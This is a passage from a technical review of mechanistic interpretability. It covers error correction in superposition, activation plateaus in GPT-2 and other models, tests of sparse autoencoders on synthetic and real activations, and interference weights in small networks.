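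Storage has no such limit, because an inactive feature adds nothing to the activation vector. If the network only has to hold the circuits' activations and never compute with them, the capacity is about e^(D/(8zd))/d, which grows exponentially with the width. With all constant factors set to 1, and again with d = 4 and z = 10, the capacities compare as follows:

| Width D | Storage only | Computation, ignoring logarithms | Computation, with the factor log T | Separate neurons for each circuit |
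|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 67,000 | 10,000 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| 40,000 | 5 × 10⁵³ | 1,000,000 | 88,000 | 10,000 |

At a width of 4,000, the logarithm cancels most of the benefit of sharing neurons. At 40,000, sharing is clearly worthwhile, but the gain in computation is still much smaller than the gain in storage. So even though a layer could store a huge number of features, we can't infer that a network computes with nearly as many.

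### A test with rotating vectors

This construction was tested in a hand-coded network whose circuits computed with a continuous quantity. Each circuit received a two-dimensional vector of length 1 and rotated it by a fixed angle in every layer, five times in all. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 circuits of width 4, which would have needed 2,228 neurons per layer without sharing neurons.

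Plain rotation doesn't meet the noise assumption, since rotating a small false vector gives another false vector of the same length. Each circuit therefore also carries an on/off indicator α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it isn't. Two of the circuit's four neurons update the indicator with a step function:

α′ = ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5).

Any α below 0.25 becomes exactly 0, and any α above 0.75 becomes exactly 1. The other two neurons rotate the vector, but with an offset that depends on α:

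| State of the circuit | Error in the input | After the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Off | The indicator reads 0.2 instead of 0 | The indicator is 0 |
| Off | The vector has length 0.1 instead of 0 | The vector has length 0 |
| On | The indicator reads 0.9 instead of 1 | The indicator is 1 |
| On | The vector is off by 0.1 | The vector is still off by 0.1 |

The network therefore corrects the indicator whether the circuit is on or off, but corrects the vector only when the circuit is off. When the circuit is on, the rotation turns the error along with the vector without changing the error's size, and each layer adds new interference.

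The results were worse than the calculation for small errors predicts. In the table below, a squared error of 1 is what we would get by ignoring the circuit and always guessing zero:

| Active circuits | Predicted squared error after rotations 1, 3 and 5 | Average circuit beats guessing | Every circuit beats guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.02, 0.03 | For 4 rotations | For 2 rotations |
| 2 | 0.03, 0.25, 0.47 | For 3 rotations | For 1 rotation |
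| 3 | 0.07, 0.49, 0.91 | For 3 rotations | Never |

With one active circuit, the predicted error after the fifth rotation is only 0.03, yet by then the average circuit did no better than guessing, so the slow build-up of error in the continuous vector can't explain the failure. The failure seems to start in the indicators of inactive circuits. If one of them rises above 0.25, the step function lets part of the error through. Neurons that should be off then switch on and pass more noise to other circuits, whose indicators fail in turn. The experimenters call this runaway process a "seizure".

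So the Boolean part of the circuit caused the collapse, even though it is the part that the network can restore. Restoration works almost perfectly up to a certain noise level, von Neumann's threshold, and breaks down beyond it. At this width, the calculation was reliable only for fewer than about 250 circuits, the number that would fit without sharing neurons.

The experimenters could have added layers that only remove errors, but such layers work only if the allowed values are discrete. They would have had to restrict the vectors' angles to a fixed list, such as multiples of 10°.

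Rotation is a demanding test because every circuit does something different and needs several layers to do it. Much of what language models have to remember may be easier, though this is still speculation. Looking up a fact might take only a layer or two, which leaves few layers for errors to build up in. Facts with the same answer could also share neurons harmlessly, since confusing "the city where Mozart was born" with "the city where *The Sound of Music* is set" doesn't matter if both lead to Salzburg. If so, a language model may need far fewer independent circuits than the number of facts it knows.

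### Plateaus in language models

If a language model removes small errors, adding a small error to its activations should hardly affect its output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, tested this on the smallest version of GPT-2. They took the activation vector of the last token at an early layer, rotated it in a random direction without changing its length, and ran the remaining layers.

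The output barely changed until the angle reached about 40°, and then it changed quickly. The flat stretch is called an activation plateau. When the starting point was an artificial vector, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output changed immediately.

This is what we would expect if the model corrects errors. A random perturbation spreads over thousands of features, so the error in each one is too small to cross its threshold. Moving towards the activation vector of another text concentrates the change in fewer features, so the plateau should be shorter in those directions, and it was. Heimersheim later lost confidence in this second result, because further work found differences between the baselines that could explain much of it. He also conceded that the plateaus might only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on vectors that never occur in practice.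 Hänni and colleagues count the plateaus as weak evidence for error correction.

Later studies made it less likely that plateaus are peculiar to one small model. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports regions of activation space where small changes barely affect the output, with sharp boundaries between them. The regions emerge during training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce them, and they become more distinct in larger models.

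Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the parts of the model responsible. They took pairs of texts that differ only in the last token and moved the activation vector in small steps from the first text's activation to the second's. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first text's output for much of the way and then jumped to the second's. For others, it changed at a fairly even rate.

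In GPT-2 Large, each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. To find out which components do this, Shinkle and Heimersheim held the output of one kind of component constant while they moved the activation vector. The plateaus disappeared when they froze the layers of neurons but changed little when they froze the attention heads. The plateaus also remained in a version of the model without layer normalisation, the operation that rescales activation vectors.

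We would expect the neurons to have a gradual effect based on the constructions, where ReLUs suppress a little noise in every layer. But any network that sorts inputs into categories also has flat regions with steep boundaries, so these experiments don't show that the network protects individual features.

Heimersheim and Mendel expected that, if SAE latents correspond to the model's features, activation vectors made by adding or removing a few latents would have plateaus like those around real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no such plateaus around vectors built from latents, even though the right choice of latents made the vectors resemble real activations in a different sensitivity test. The paper doesn't settle why. The latents may be poor estimates of the features, or the theory of plateaus may be wrong because a plateau depends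 on more than which features are active.

### Does the model protect particular directions?

A model can correct errors in superposition only if it responds to feature directions but not to mixtures of them, because interference is such a mixture. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested six language models for this difference in response.

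They took the layer-2 activation vectors of 30 short web texts, rotated each vector towards a given direction, and measured how far the activations near the end of the model moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the angle at which the median movement crosses a threshold. This threshold is half the largest movement that both directions in a pair can reach. They measured the angle for each direction in the pair and for many mixtures of the two.

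Let x and y be the amounts of the two directions in a perturbation that just breaks the plateau, each measured in units of what it takes to break the plateau with that direction alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

If p = 2, the curve is a circle, and a mixture needs the same total length as either direction alone, so neither direction is special to the model. As p grows, the curve approaches a square, in which each direction has an independent threshold. At the square, an even mixture needs a perturbation about 41% longer than either direction alone, because each part has to reach its threshold by itself.

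There is a mathematical reason to look for p above 2. At p = 2, the response depends on a weighted sum of squares, which a D × D matrix describes completely. Such a matrix has at most D separate directions of sensitivity, too few for features in superposition. If the sensitivities are all equal, no direction stands out, and if they differ, mixtures of the most sensitive features have more effect than the least sensitive feature.

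They estimated feature directions in three ways. The first was to take the difference between the average activations of matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". This gave 33 contrastive directions, which covered concepts such as gender, wealth and tense as well as natural and programming languages. The second was MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers and needs no labelled texts. The third was to use the most active SAE latents.

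The strictest control used the contrastive recipe on randomly paired texts, which keeps the statistics of real activations but removes the shared concept. The results for Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, were as follows. The last column converts each mean into the extra length that an even mixture needs:

| Directions | Mean p (95% confidence interval) | Median p | Extra length for an even mixture |
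|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 3% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | 1% |
| Random directions | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 1% |

The contrastive directions clearly differ from the controls. Their mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across all six models and with other layers, thresholds, texts and measures of the response. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The evidence for MELBO is weaker, because its confidence interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps with that of the strictest control.

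The effect is small, though. The best candidates require 6% more length for an even mixture, while a model with fully independent thresholds would require 41% more.

Part of the reason may be that the candidates only approximate the true features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked this with a toy network that removes noise from Boolean inputs. It has 1,024 neurons for 4,096 to 16,384 features, exactly two of which are active, each at value 1. Along the true feature directions, p was between 3 and 3.4, which corresponds to 12% to 15% extra length. Along directions with an overlap of about 0.8 with the true ones, p fell to 2.3–2.6, close to the values in language models.

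So the language models could have a higher p along their true features, but the toy network doesn't show that they do. Its features are Boolean, it has only two layers, and its activation function, the cube of a hyperbolic tangent, is unusually flat around zero. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the toy network's exact values.

The toy network was perturbed only along inactive features. A p above 2 can arise if a network only clears small false signals from inactive features, so it doesn't by itself show that active features take discrete values. The rotation circuits clear such signals but leave their active vectors unchanged. To test whether a language model also restores active features to a standard strength, we would have to make an active feature slightly stronger or weaker and see whether later layers undo the change.

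### Other explanations for the exponent

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus might not come from error correction. Training could have made the model robust to small changes for other reasons, and the model might correct errors in a way that leaves no plateaus. They argue that their main result would hold anyway, because the model would still treat the candidate directions differently from the controls.

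Another possibility is that real activations lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that the model moves slightly displaced vectors back to it. This would correct errors without requiring a fixed direction for every feature. On a circle, for example, it would mean restoring a point's distance from the center while leaving its angle alone. It would suit the feature manifolds that language models use for quantities such as dates and character counts. A test with pairs of fixed directions can't easily distinguish this kind of correction from thresholds on separate features.

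If a model does protect its features in this way, every true feature direction should have p above 2, but other directions may too, so a high exponent is not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest possible p, hoping to find features without labelled texts. They found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features.

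## Feature-finding methods tested on synthetic data and then on language models

Searching for directions that a model protects has not yet produced a list of the model's features. Researchers usually estimate features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They can check the estimates directly only on synthetic activations, whose features are known. How well this check predicts success on a language model depends on how closely the synthetic features resemble real ones.

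### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

An SAE has an encoder, which computes a list of latent values z from an activation vector h, and a decoder, which rebuilds h from z:

z = ReLU(Eh + b), h′ = Dz + c.

Each column of D is the direction of one latent, usually with length 1, and there are usually many more latents than dimensions. Training minimises

|h − h′|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds an amount proportional to the value of each active latent, which pushes most latents to zero.

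This design builds in several toy-model assumptions. The decoder can only add up fixed directions, one per feature, as in the additive model. The ReLU keeps latents from being negative and makes them exactly zero when they are off. The penalty favours explanations with few active features. The encoder computes every latent in one linear step followed by a threshold, so unlike a greedy method, it can't subtract a strong feature before detecting weak ones.

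The L1 penalty also distorts continuous values. If a latent's true value is v, the loss (x − v)² + λx is smallest at x = v − λ/2, or at zero if v is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a value of 2 becomes 1.5, 0.6 becomes 0.1 and 0.4 becomes 0. We could undo the shrinkage by rescaling if the features were Boolean, but weak activations of continuous features are lost.

Newer designs avoid the shrinkage by controlling the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps the k largest latents on every input, and BatchTopK keeps an average of k per input. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and leaves larger values unchanged. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activations by itself, so that the smallest group learns general concepts. Matching pursuit SAEs use the greedy method.

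### The 2022 test and its mismatch

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested a simple L1 SAE in 2022, in Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Their synthetic data had twice as many features as dimensions. The features had random directions, some correlation and exponentially declining frequencies. When a feature was active, its value was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The SAE recovered nearly all the directions over an almost tenfold range of L1 penalties, and still did so with up to eight times as many latents as features.

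For language models, the researchers had to look for other signs of a correct dictionary. On the synthetic data, some latents never fired once the dictionary was too large, the loss had a flat region at good settings, and dictionaries of different sizes contained similar features. The researchers expected this similarity because there are many incorrect sets of features but only one correct set.

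None of these signs appeared clearly in a six-layer language model of width 256. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, the loss had no obvious optimum, and dictionaries of different sizes learned different features. The report inferred, very tentatively, that the model had over 100,000 features. One of the researchers later regretted publishing the number because many readers took it too seriously.

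Conjecture listed possible reasons for the mismatch, including noise in real activations and features that correspond to a range of directions instead of one. Commenters added that two features per dimension produce too little strong interference, and that real features may differ in scale, unlike the synthetic ones.

In *Minor sparse coding update* (early 2023), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge raised the ratio to eight features per dimension, switched to power-law frequencies, and used a much smaller language model, with a residual width of 16. The synthetic and real results now looked much more alike. But the researchers had changed several things at once, and they suspected that the main problem in 2022 had been undertrained SAEs. They had not tested the objection about scale, and they still listed the magnitudes of real features as an open question.

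### More realistic synthetic data

Two studies used much harder synthetic data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) built a standard benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the features independent but packed them more densely.

| | 2022 interim report | SynthSAEBench | Korznikov and colleagues |
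|---|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 2 | 21 (16,384 in 768) | 32 (3,200 in 100) |
| Frequencies | Exponential decline | Power law, exponent 0.5 | Equal, or evenly spread on a logarithmic scale |
| Active values | Uniform, 0 to 1 | Gaussian with means of 4 to 5 | Log-normal |
| Dependence | Correlation | Correlation and hierarchy | None |
| Number of latents | Varied | A quarter of the features | Equal to the features |

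In SynthSAEBench, 10,880 of the features form trees. A child such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent "dog" is, and siblings are never active together. About 34 features are active per input. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than there are true features.

No method recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs came closest, although their reconstructions were poor. Matching pursuit reconstructed best, but its latents matched the true features poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU fell between these two and performed nearly equally. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the same patterns occur on language models.

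The benchmark also reproduces a common complaint about SAEs, that their latents detect features less well than supervised probes do. The measure is F1, which combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's activations that it catches. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while probes trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features. Allowing more active latents caught more of the true activations but added false ones, as it does in language models.

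When the features were packed into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. Its flexible encoder learned to use accidental overlaps between directions. Greedy subtraction works well when the directions are known, as in the earlier examples, but here it made them harder to learn.

Another experiment varied the spread of the active values. A larger spread made the learned directions more accurate, but it made the latents worse at detecting features, because weak activations are hard to distinguish from interference. Some of the loss in detection may come from how the benchmark defines an active feature. At the largest spread, a standard deviation of 10 around means of 4 to 5, about a third of the "active" values fall below zero and are reset to zero. The benchmark still counts these features as active, which would limit even a perfect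 detector to an F1 of about 0.8.

These results show that SAEs can fail even when the additive model is exactly true. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs are the bottleneck, rather than the idea that features are directions. That holds for their benchmark, but in language models both the SAEs and that idea may be at fault. The benchmark contains no curved features or added noise, so it can't reproduce failures that depend on them.

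### Good reconstructions without the right features

Korznikov and colleagues gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active latents (20). When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, but explained about 67% of the variance.

With unequal frequencies, all four methods explained about 71%. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Missing the remaining features had little effect on the share explained because the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%.

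This test is extremely crowded, with 20 features of value 1 active in 100 dimensions, so interference has a standard deviation of about 0.45. Under the Gaussian approximation, an encoder that read along the true directions and kept the 20 largest readouts would pick only about seven of the active features. In SynthSAEBench, interference is only about 0.21 times a typical active value. The crowded test shows that a good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features, but it is weaker evidence of how often SAEs fail in wide layers.

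The methods' rankings also depend on the setup. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own versions of the methods on SynthSAEBench, TopK recovered the features best and Matryoshka worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best, although they did not include plain TopK and measured recovery differently. TopK did not keep its advantage in the tests on language models either.

### Hierarchy and correlation

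The sparsity penalty can be lower for a wrong dictionary than for the right one. Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about a retriever activates both at value 1. With two separate latents, the L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. One latent that points halfway between the directions can reconstruct the same vector with a value of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. TopK also favors the combined latent, since it uses one slot instead of two.

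When a single latent represents both "dog" and "retriever", the general "dog" latent does not activate on retrievers, even though the dog feature is present. This failure is called absorption, and the dog latent's encoder can produce it by subtracting the retriever direction from the dog direction. If every breed gets a combined latent, the general dog latent may disappear, which is a case of feature splitting. Both cases violate the assumption that features are independent, since a retriever is always a dog. Matryoshka SAEs probably do well on hierarchical data because their smallest group of latents has to represent dogs without using the breed latents.

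Correlation causes a different problem, called hedging, when an SAE has too few latents. Suppose it has one for "December" but none for "Christmas", and the two features have perpendicular directions. Christmas is on in half of the texts that mention December and a tenth of the others. If the latent fires exactly when December is on, the squared error is smallest when its direction is the difference between the average activations with and without December. With all active values at 1, this is

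December + (0.5 − 0.1) × Christmas.

The learned direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.93 with the true one, but it reconstructs the activations better. Without correlation, the second term would be zero. As expected, stronger correlations in SynthSAEBench led most SAEs to explain more variance but made their latents slightly worse detectors.

### Features that are active most of the time

SAEs often contain dense latents, which fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. These could be artifacts of training or real features that aren't sparse. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on the small language model Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of sparse latents did not have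 this effect, so the dense signal comes from the model.

Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens were paired with a latent that had nearly the opposite direction. An SAE needs such a pair to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, because its latents can't be negative. Some dense latents tracked the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, which, like latitude, always has a value.

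Quantities represented along a curve cause a related problem. SAE-like tools divide the curve among many latents, as they did with the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If an SAE has to represent points on a circle with one active latent at a time, four evenly spaced latents leave 18% of the squared length unexplained, 12 leave about 2% and 24 about 0.6%. Adding latents always reduces the error, so the number of latents depends on the size of the dictionary and doesn't show how many separate features the model has. With two active latents per input, four latents would reconstruct the circle perfectly.

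### The part that SAEs leave out

SAEs also leave part of the activations unexplained. The fully trained SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues left 11% to 20% of the variance unexplained in two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B. This residual could contain structure that no sparse sum of fixed directions can represent, which would contradict the additive model. But its size alone is no evidence against the model, because their SAEs also left 5% to 23% unexplained on SynthSAEBench, where the additive model is exactly true.

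### How often and how strongly latents fire

The frequencies of SAE latents in language models range from dense to extremely rare, and the middle of the range follows a power law with an exponent near 1. SynthSAEBench uses an exponent of 0.5, so its hundredth most frequent feature fires about a third as often as its tenth.

The rarest latents may not be separate features. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes a cluster of ultra-rare latents. Nearly all of their encoders point in the same direction, and 95% of them fired on one input. The same direction appeared in SAEs trained with different random seeds, so it probably comes from the model, but its meaning remained unclear.

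There is much less evidence about how strongly features activate. Vompa found that strengths fall steeply from the strongest active feature to the weakest, which suggests a wide spread. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched only the total length of the activation vectors, which has a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 5 in one layer of the language model Pythia-160m. In their benchmark, a single feature at ten times its usual strength would roughly double that length. No more than about 4% of inputs can have twice the mean length, whatever the shape of the distribution. With 34 active features per input, about one activation in 800 could still be ten times its usual strength, so these figures don't rule out heavy tails.

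Quirke and colleagues' binary SAEs reconstructed activations less well, which shows that reconstruction depends on the magnitudes of latents as well as on which latents are on. Sun and colleagues provide evidence that magnitudes also relate to behaviour. In Gemma, the combined activation of one pair of opposite latents closely tracked the entropy of the next-token prediction, a measure of the model's uncertainty.

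Most evaluations ignore the size of a latent's activations. In a common interpretability test, a language model describes a latent and then predicts which texts activate it, but not how strongly. A direct test of magnitudes would replace every active value of a latent with that latent's average and measure how much worse the language model predicts text. This drop in prediction quality could then be compared across kinds of latents, such as those for words and those for positions.

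### Directions held near random

If standard scores show that an SAE has found a model's features, an SAE that can't learn features should score much worse. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with three handicapped versions. One kept the decoder directions fixed at random values, one fixed the encoder, and one let each decoder direction move only as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

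| SAE | Variance explained | Detection with one latent | Detection with five latents | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder held near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On the interpretability test, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the one held near random scored 0.88, so such scores can't show that an SAE has learned the right directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that SAE quality scores were also broadly similar for trained transformers and for transformers with random weights.

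The paper's claim that the handicapped SAEs "match" trained ones is too strong. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in 41 of 60 comparisons of single-latent detection or editing.

The directions also have considerable freedom even when they are held near their random starting points. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature, while two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a feature lying within the allowed range of any latent is practically zero, which rules out close matches but not partial ones. Even a limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of about 0.31 to a feature, and the SAE's scores were only somewhat lower under that limit. The encoder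 was also free to learn. The SAEs with completely fixed directions, which are a stricter control, reconstructed much less.

The editing test measures whether changing latents can, for example, move Paris to Japan while leaving its language French, and averages the success on both parts. An edit that does nothing passes the second part, so it should score about 0.5. One handicapped SAE for a Llama layer explained none of the variance and detected concepts no better than chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. Similar editing scores in that layer are therefore weak evidence that the SAEs are equally good.

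In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited a widely used set of SAE tests and found that two should not be used at all and that the others were noisier than researchers had assumed. Earlier claims of success based on such scores need a random control before they count as evidence for particular features.

### Evidence from interventions

Interventions with suitable controls provide better evidence. Sun and colleagues removed individual latent directions from Gemma's activations and measured the entropy of its predictions. Removing some directions that the output matrix barely responds to changed the entropy much more than removing latents from a control group of 50 random ones. The effect was much smaller when they froze the model's normalisation step. This supports the account that the model uses these directions to adjust its confidence through normalisation.

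They also steered the model along pairs of opposite latents in which the active one switched when a text changed topic. For several pairs, steering moved the continuation towards the topic that the latent had marked earlier in the same text. A language model compared these continuations with examples from the same text or from other texts. It rated the match unclear in at most about 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The directions had a reliable effect, but their meaning seemed to depend on the context. This contradicts the assumption behind most labels for latents that a direction means the same thing everywhere.

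Researchers disagree about how useful SAEs are for steering in general. The AxBench study found that even simple baselines outperform them, but *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a response arguing that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. A latent may also steer a model successfully without being one of the model's features, because pushing along a mixture of features can also have a predictable effect.

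### Interference weights

Even a perfect list of features would not make a network's weights easy to read. We can multiply the matrices between two features to get a single number, called a virtual weight, that describes how one affects the other. If the features are in superposition, their overlaps also produce virtual weights between unrelated features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these interference weights.

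The toy model is the 2022 autoencoder with 100 features in 20 dimensions, viewed as a circuit that should copy each feature to its own output. The virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW, and only the 100 diagonal entries do this copying. If all feature directions have length 1, the lower bound on their overlap implies that the other 9,900 entries have a typical size of at least 0.2.

The toy model predicts two ways to recognise interference weights. Removing a real weight should increase the loss, while removing an interference weight should leave it unchanged or reduce it. Networks that differ only in their random seeds should also share the real weights but not the interference weights. Olah and colleagues note that weights in Anthropic's earlier study of a one-layer language model showed similar patterns, but they describe their results as very preliminary.

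Interference weights can be large, so discarding small weights may not remove them all. A second toy model with a more complicated circuit had real and interference weights of similar sizes. In another toy model, the features were split into two groups, and features from different groups never occurred together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. Training puts little pressure on a network to reduce overlaps between features that never occur together, so some of the largest weights may have no effect on real inputs.

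*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) tested the prediction about the loss in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. After the token "IN", the largest virtual weight on the direct path from input to output makes "utions" more likely. That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. The weight connects a known input token to a known output token, so it can't be the result of a badly trained SAE.

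To study the rest of the network, they replaced its neurons with the latents of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input. This gave about 331 million virtual weights. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes, as the more complicated toy model had suggested. A weight's effect on the model's output was a better guide to whether it was helpful than its size was, and the weights with the largest effects were nearly all helpful. Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest effects raised the loss by only 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3.

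But the circuit was still large and hard to read after interference was removed. The remaining 30% was about 99 million weights, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. Nearly half of the virtual weights in a random sample helped on average. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of features would make the network sparser.

The trained language model therefore also had harmful weights, which were again hard to recognise by size. Their cause is less certain. Superposition could explain them, but training stopped while the loss was still falling, so some could be left over from random initialisation. Training wider versions for longer would help to separate these explanations, since weights caused by superposition should shrink as the layer gets wider. The evidence for larger models is only indirect. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connect features that never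 occurred together in millions of tokens, but nobody has measured whether those weights are harmful.
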